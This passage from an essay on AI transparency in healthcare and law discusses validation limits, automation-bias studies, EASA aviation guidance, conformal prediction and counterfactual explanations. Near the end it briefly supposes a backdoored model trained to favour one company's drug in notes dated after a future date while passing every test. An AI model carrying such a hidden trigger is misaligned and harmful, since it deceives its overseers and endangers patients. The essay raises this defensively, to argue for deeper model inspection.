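The calculation also holds only if future cases resemble the test cases. If only 300 of the 30,000 patients were pregnant, the bound for pregnant patients is 1 in 100, not 1 in 10,000. If none were, the test gives no bound for them. Ten X-rays of the same patient aren't ten independent cases. And if every image came from the hospitals that supplied the training data, even a large test might not reveal the kind of shortcut that Zech and colleagues found.

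Testing also needs a correct answer to compare with the model's. Doctors can often get one later from a biopsy or from what happens to the patient. In law, the only available answer may be what a judge decided, so a model that agrees with 95% of past asylum rulings may have learned the judges' mistakes. When a judge jails a defendant before trial, nobody finds out whether that person would have come back to court if released.

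### A sepsis model that failed in use

The Epic Sepsis Model shows how much a simple test can reveal. Epic, a large US supplier of electronic health records, sold the model to hospitals to warn staff about patients who might be developing sepsis. In 2021, Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation in which the model missed 67% of sepsis cases and raised alarms for many patients who didn't have sepsis. The model was a form of regression, not a transformer, and the main reason outsiders couldn't inspect it was that it was Epic's property.

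Wong and colleagues found the failure by comparing the model's scores with the patients' outcomes, without examining its internal workings. Any hospital that kept good records could have noticed a failure this large from a small number of cases. Among 50 patients with sepsis, a model that misses 67% would miss about 33.

But many hospitals were already using the model when the study appeared. Testing protects patients only if someone does it in time and publishes the result. The comparison also couldn't show why the model missed so many cases. A developer would need to know that to fix the model, though hospitals could decide to stop relying on it without knowing.

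### Do explanations improve doctors' decisions?

If explanations help doctors decide when to overrule a model, doctors who see them should reject more bad advice. The most direct test is to include some wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* describes a study in which explanations helped, but all the advice was correct, so the study can't show whether explanations would also make people more likely to accept a mistake.

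Jabbour and colleagues (2023) included bad advice in a randomised study of US clinicians. The clinicians read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The advice came from image classifiers rather than language models. Some of it was from a sound model and some from a model deliberately biased, for example, towards diagnosing pneumonia in older patients.

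The sound model's advice made the clinicians somewhat more accurate, and slightly more so when it came with highlights on the X-ray. Biased advice made them clearly less accurate, and adding highlights did not significantly reduce the harm. The highlights could mark parts of the image unrelated to the disease, which should have been a warning, but many clinicians apparently didn't treat it as one.

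The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study with a similar result for ordinary advice. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans and were right 82.5% of the time without AI and 87.7% with a model's prediction. Adding a map of the areas that influenced the prediction raised accuracy to 88.5%, but this improvement was not statistically significant.

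There is less evidence about highlights from transformers. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025), Carvallo, Parra and colleagues asked five medical experts to sort 1,000 research articles by type, such as randomised trials and systematic reviews. XLNet, a transformer, suggested a label, and the software highlighted the words that received the most attention in XLNet's last layer. The experts rated how helpful this was from 1 to 5.

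The experts' average ratings for the highlights were mostly between 1.6 and 2.6, varying with the type of article and how the software displayed them. They rated coloured backgrounds higher than bars under the words. They gave the model's estimated probability that its label was right an average of more than 4. This makes sense, since users can be more careful when the probability is low, although an overconfident model can mislead them. The study included only five experts and measured their opinions, not whether they made better decisions.

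### Written explanations from a language model

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested written explanations on 101 US radiologists. Each diagnosed the same 20 published cases from short descriptions and scans. A control group had no AI advice. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

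| GPT-4's advice | How often its top diagnosis was right | Radiologists' gain over the control group | How often they followed a wrong top diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| List of five diagnoses | 65% | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the accompanying explanation was right. Radiologists who saw the reasoning did best, and Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped them find and correct GPT-4's errors. This seems right when the reasoning is compared with the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five can seem complete, so people stop looking for other possibilities.

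The comparison with unexplained advice gives that conclusion much weaker support. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with little or no explanation. Some of the advantage for radiologists who saw the reasoning must have come from better advice, because GPT-4 got one more case right when it wrote out its reasoning. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where GPT-4's advice was equally accurate in every format, the reasoning had no significant benefit, although this excluded cases where the advice could have made a larger difference. Another analysis, which adjusted for GPT-4's mistakes, did favour the reasoning.

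The radiologists also seem to have paid little attention to whether the reasoning was correct. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, they followed it 90.8% of the time if the reasoning was also right and 94.0% of the time if the reasoning was wrong. If they had checked each step carefully, flawed reasoning would probably have made them more hesitant, although they may have recognised the correct diagnosis from the scan.

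The estimate for wrong advice with reasoning comes from only four of the 20 cases, and GPT-4 is now an old model. The radiologists also weren't treating real patients. Still, the list and the reasoning were about equally long, and the experiment suggests that the form of an explanation can matter a great deal and that giving doctors more text doesn't necessarily make them more critical.

### Automation bias

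People often follow bad advice even when they have the skill to reject it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves, so the study involved no transformer or other working model. To build trust, they made the first ten suggestions correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

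| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. In practice, wrong suggestions would usually be rarer than 12 in 40, so doctors might be less alert to them, or might be misled less often overall.

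These results suggest that human review protects patients less than it seems to. Suppose a model is wrong in 5% of cases. If doctors correct 80% of its errors, 1% of patients still get a wrong result. If they correct only 20%, roughly the share that the least experienced radiologists corrected, 4% do. A hospital therefore can't determine how safe a model is by testing it without doctors and assuming they will catch most of its mistakes.

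*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomised trial in which physicians who used an advanced language model showed significant automation bias when its advice was wrong. Such models' fluent, confident style may worsen this bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes this as plausible but not directly tested in the studies it found.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. It also reports that people defer more to a model when its answer is harder to check. If so, an explanation should help most when it makes checking easier, for example by quoting the sentence in a patient's notes that mentions an allergy. A general account of why a diagnosis is plausible may make it more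 convincing without making it easier to check.

A model can also reinforce a mistake that the doctor has already made. *AI and XAI second opinion* calls this false confirmation and warns that such errors are very hard to detect. The doctor may stop looking when the model's output matches her own conclusion, whereas a different output would give her a reason to look again.

Doctors sometimes make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a later trial in which GPT-4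 modestly improved physicians' performance. A rule that only required doctors to be more sceptical could therefore also harm patients.

Experiments with planted errors may exaggerate how much doctors defer in ordinary work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics, where the researchers checked whether doctors had copied a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could hardly distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who didn't. The researchers consider this compelling evidence against direct copying. But the comparison covered notes as a whole, so it can't show what the doctors did when the chatbot was wrong.

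A hospital could test whether a model's explanations help its own doctors overrule the model when it is wrong. The doctors would work with the model on cases where some of its advice is wrong, with and without the explanations. The hospital can't infer the answer from results for other models or from how helpful its doctors say the explanations are.

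## What would adequate transparency require?

Whether a system is transparent enough depends on who needs the explanation and what they need to do with it. An explanation that helps a doctor overrule a model may be useless to a patient who wants to contest its advice, or to an engineer who has to repair the model.

*The Glass Box Paradox*, by the law professor Nita Farahany (2025), compares several explanations for a refused credit card. Telling the applicant that the model has 175 billion parameters doesn't help her. If she learns that her debt-to-income ratio is 47% and the limit is 43%, she can pay off some debt and reapply, although Farahany warns that people may have made up such a reason after the decision. Farahany ranks transparency by what it allows a person to do. At the lowest level, people learn only that a company used AI. At higher levels, they can ask how changing a fact would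 affect the decision, and then dispute it before someone who can reverse it. Farahany thinks real transparency requires at least this right to dispute the decision.

The same approach works for the other people who deal with a model:

| Who | Question | Information needed | Method | Test of adequacy | Possible today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient or litigant | What would have changed the outcome, and how can I contest it? | The facts used, changes that would reverse the result, and who can reconsider it | Rerunning the model with changed facts; human review | The result changes as promised when the person corrects a fact | Yes for short forms, only partly for long documents |
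| Clinician or judge | Should I rely on this output now? | Sources, uncertainty, and whether the case resembles those tested | Quoted passages, conformal prediction, checks on the input | Users reject more wrong outputs without rejecting more right ones | Largely, if the model chooses from a list; less so for free text |
| Regulator | How does the system fail, and for whom? | Error rates by group and setting, and records of incidents | External validation, audits, monitoring | Independent auditors reproduce the results and find planted faults | Yes, but many developers don't give enough access |
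| Developer | Which mechanism should I repair? | The part of the model that causes the error | Patching, feature analysis, attribution graphs | The repair works on new cases and causes no new errors | Sometimes |

### A standard from aviation

Aviation regulators already separate explanations by audience. In the second version of its machine learning guidance, published in March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) says that engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators need detailed information about a model's inner workings, for example to find bias left over from training. Pilots and air traffic controllers need information that suits their task and arrives in time to use. EASA considers an explanation relevant for them if they can use it to judge whether the system's decision is appropriate.

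How much explanation a pilot needs depends on what the system does. EASA thinks the existing rules for cockpit displays are enough for a system that only helps the crew spot other aircraft. If a system recommends a diversion route, the pilot needs an explanation because she has to decide whether to take the route. With a fully autonomous system, no operator needs an explanation, but engineers and investigators still do.

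Much of this guidance would carry over to hospitals, with the doctor in the pilot's place, but it has no real equivalent of the patient. Unlike passengers on a plane flown by autopilot, patients and benefit claimants may have to contest a decision about them personally, so medicine and law need a third kind of explanation.

EASA accepts that developers may not always be able to open the "black box", and it deals with the remaining risk partly by restricting use. Initially, it will not accept machine learning in aircraft components at the two highest levels of criticality. The explanation methods in its guidance, such as saliency maps, are examples for convolutional networks, so the guidance offers little help with explaining a transformer. The guidance is also still changing, and EASA (2026) consulted until August on a third version that covers more autonomous systems.

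### A treatment suggestion in a hospital

Suppose a woman arrives at a hospital with a blood clot in her lung. The options are tablets at home, treatment in hospital, or a drug that dissolves the clot but can cause serious bleeding. Given these options, a language model suggests tablets at home, and the doctor has to decide whether to rely on this suggestion.

The doctor needs sources he can open and check. The software could display the relevant passage of a guideline beside the matching lines in the patient's notes, such as an oxygen reading of 96%. An ordinary program can confirm that each quotation appears word for word in the document and hide any that doesn't. It can't confirm that the passage supports the suggestion or that nothing else in the notes counts against it. The hospital could have specialists check a random sample of past suggestions for unsupported claims and missing facts.

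EASA also wants systems to monitor whether their inputs stay within the conditions developers designed them for. In the hospital, a warning could appear if the oxygen reading is nine hours old or if the patient weighs more than anyone in the test group. The doctor could then repeat the measurement or ignore the suggestion.

He would also like to know how likely the suggestion is to be right. Vellore and Jha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers*, warn that a model's softmax probabilities don't reliably show this. Conformal prediction instead gives a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 95%. A simple version works like this:

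1. The hospital selects 99 past patients whose records played no part in the model's training. A panel of specialists decides which treatment was right for each.
2. For each of these patients, software subtracts the probability that the model gave to the right treatment from 1. If the probability was 0.7, the patient's score is 0.3, and a high score means that the model did badly.
3. For the new patient, the software calculates a score for every treatment, as if that treatment were the right one.
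4. It counts the past patients whose scores were at least as high, adds 1 and divides by 100 (the 99 past patients plus the new one). The result is the treatment's p-value.
5. It keeps every treatment with a p-value above 0.05.

For the woman with the clot, the results might be:

| Treatment | Model's probability | Score | Past scores at least as high | p-value | In the 95% set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
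| Tablets at home | 0.55 | 0.45 | 30 | 0.31 | Yes |
| Treatment in hospital | 0.40 | 0.60 | 14 | 0.15 | Yes |
| Clot-dissolving drug | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.02 | No |

The doctor now sees two treatments instead of one, which is a good reason to examine the patient again before sending her home.

The method works for any model, however opaque. If the new patient is like the past ones, the score for her right treatment is equally likely to have any rank among all 100 scores. The software leaves out the right treatment only if its score is among the five highest, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. Vellore and Jha use a more elaborate score for BERT-type classifiers, which compares a text's internal vector with those of training examples that have the same label and those that have different ones.

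The guarantee is only an average over all patients, so a hospital could reach 95% overall with 98% for the nine in ten patients who have ordinary clots and 68% for the rest. Vellore and Jha also describe a version that groups past patients by their correct treatment and ranks each group separately, so the guarantee holds for each treatment. But the software needs at least 19 past patients in a treatment's group before it can rule that treatment out at the 95% level. The guarantee still wouldn't cover other groups that the hospital hasn't separated, such as pregnant women.

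Conformal prediction also requires the new patient and the past ones to be exchangeable, which means shuffling their order would make no statistical difference. This fails if doctors start using the model mainly for difficult cases, or if a new guideline changes which treatment is right. "Right" also means only that the panel chose the treatment. The set doesn't show the doctor which fact made the case difficult.

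The patient may ask what would have kept her in hospital. The doctor can enter lower oxygen readings and find, for example, that the suggestion changes at 91%. The patient might then mention that she felt much worse overnight, or that she lives alone, which isn't in her notes.

Suppose the hospital later discovers that three patients became seriously ill after following the model's suggestion to go home, and that none had an oxygen reading on file. A regulator would want to know how often this happens and at which hospitals. The developer would have to find out why the model treats a missing reading like a normal one, which might require analyzing the model's internals. Meanwhile, the hospital could prevent the tool from running without a reading.

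### A refused disability benefit

Suppose a man claims a disability benefit. A transformer scores his claim from a form and a medical report, and the agency approves claims that score 60 or more. His claim scores 48, and an official refuses it.

In 2017, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed counterfactual explanations for people in his position. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the facts that would have produced a different result. Software looks for the changed facts x′ that make this quantity as small as possible:

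λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's score after the change, y′ is the score the man needs, and d is the distance between the changed facts and his real ones, x. The software raises λ until the score is close enough to y′. To compare changes in different kinds of facts, Wachter and colleagues suggested dividing each change by how much that fact typically varies between people.

Suppose each of these changes would raise the man's score to 60:

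| Fact | In his file | Changed to | Typical variation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance he can walk | 200 metres | 80 metres | 100 metres | 1.2 |
| Weekly hours of work | 12 | 0 | 8 | 1.5 |
| Age of medical report | 14 months | 2 months | 6 months | 2.0 |

The formula selects the change in walking distance because it is the smallest. But the man can't honestly report a different distance unless the current figure is wrong. The change in working hours is much more useful if he lost his job in the spring and can prove it. He could also ask his doctor for a new report. The agency should therefore give him several counterfactuals and let him try changes of his own.

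Even several counterfactuals can leave out what matters most, especially when the model's input also includes a long medical report. Slack and colleagues showed in 2021 that developers can manipulate a model so that its counterfactuals seem to require equally large changes from different groups, although some people could get a better result with much smaller changes.

A counterfactual can also be accurate without justifying the decision. If the man's score would rise to 60 if he lived in a different district, the agency has explained the refusal but has no good defence of it. If the score rises when someone rewords the medical report without changing its meaning, the agency shouldn't use the model to refuse claims at all.

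To contest the refusal, the man needs an official who can weigh the evidence again and reverse the decision. She has to compare the medical report with the legal criteria herself, because the score alone is not a reason to refuse him. A regulator could check how often appeals succeed. If officials reverse 40% of refusals for people with mental illness and 10% for everyone else, the system is probably wrong more often about the first group. The developer could then look for the cause, such as a tendency to treat "attends appointments alone" as a sign that someone can work.

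The man can also check the agency's explanation, but only if the agency has kept the model. If he proves that he no longer works, nothing else changes, and the same model still scores him below 60, the explanation was wrong.

### Records and fixed versions

AI failures are hard to reproduce because outputs vary with wording and earlier conversation, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026). Good records make failures easier to reproduce. EASA wants recording in aviation systems to start automatically and to store enough for investigators to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs and how the crew interacted with the system. Investigators should also get the tools to read the data.

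For a language model, a hospital or agency would have to keep:

- the full prompt, including any instructions that the user didn't see
- the documents that a search returned
- the model version and the settings for random sampling
- the output, and what the doctor or official did with it

The agency could test the records by giving an outside team the file on an old refusal and checking whether the team gets the same score. The records would contain sensitive health information, so the agency would need to limit access to them and delete them after the deadline for appeals.

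EASA's 2024 guidance covers only models frozen at approval, not those that keep learning in use. A hospital's contract could similarly require the supplier to give notice before changing the model, its instructions or its collection of guidelines. The hospital could then run the same test cases on the new version before switching. However, a frozen model keeps its known errors until the hospital approves a replacement.

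### What developers let outsiders see

Auditors need more than an ordinary user's access. To find out how a system fails and for whom, they have to run thousands of cases through the exact version in use and see the developer's test data and incident records. To find some hidden shortcuts, they also need the numbers inside the model, as the pathology researchers did. A regulator could check the auditors by planting a fault in a copy of the system and seeing whether they find it. In a paper for a conference in September, EASA (2026) suggested that aviation authorities work out what documents, test evidence and audit access they need, and what an independent party should assess.

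Most developers disclose much less than auditors would need. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, covering matters such as training data, testing and how models are used after release. The average score was 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Seven companies in the middle, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, averaged 36.

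The fall since 2024 may partly reflect stricter scoring. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, explains that the researchers changed the indicators and made several stricter. But some companies also stopped disclosing some information. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. A hospital therefore can't tell whether a model did well on a medical exam because the questions were in its training data. Only some companies let outside evaluators test their models before release. Publishing a model's parameters doesn't guarantee openness about other matters. DeepSeek and Alibaba both publish parameters, but they scored 32 and 26 for transparency.

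EU law now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (March 2026), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz reported finding none from leading developers such as OpenAI, Google and xAI. Four of the five summaries they reviewed, mostly from open-source developers, were good enough.

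The index measures disclosure, so IBM's score of 95 doesn't mean that IBM can explain why its model gave a particular answer. But companies must already know much of what they leave out, such as where they got their training data. They could publish it, or show it to auditors in confidence, without any advance in interpretability.

### Conditions that nobody has tested

Counterfactuals, source checks, conformal prediction and audits provide little assurance about situations unlike those tested. A counterfactual describes the model's behaviour near one case. Conformal prediction assumes that new patients resemble past ones, and a log records a failure only after it happens.

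If engineers had faithful knowledge of the mechanism by which the model handles a missing oxygen reading, they could predict the error before it harmed anyone. Gao and colleagues similarly worked out from a circuit that very long lists would mislead their small model. Such knowledge would be especially valuable against deliberate tampering. A model trained to favour one company's drug in any note dated after next January could pass every test that used existing notes.

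Knowledge of how a model works would have to be nearly complete to give strong assurance. An engineer who finds a safe mechanism hasn't ruled out another that takes over in unusual cases, and current methods show only a small part of what a large model does. Doctors would also still need medical evidence, because knowing exactly how a model uses an oxygen reading doesn't show that it uses the reading correctly.

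In the meantime, a hospital can follow EASA's example and restrict a model to uses where there is enough evidence that it works. If the tests included only adults, for example, the hospital could set the software not to run for children. That wouldn't protect an adult with a combination of conditions that the tests missed.
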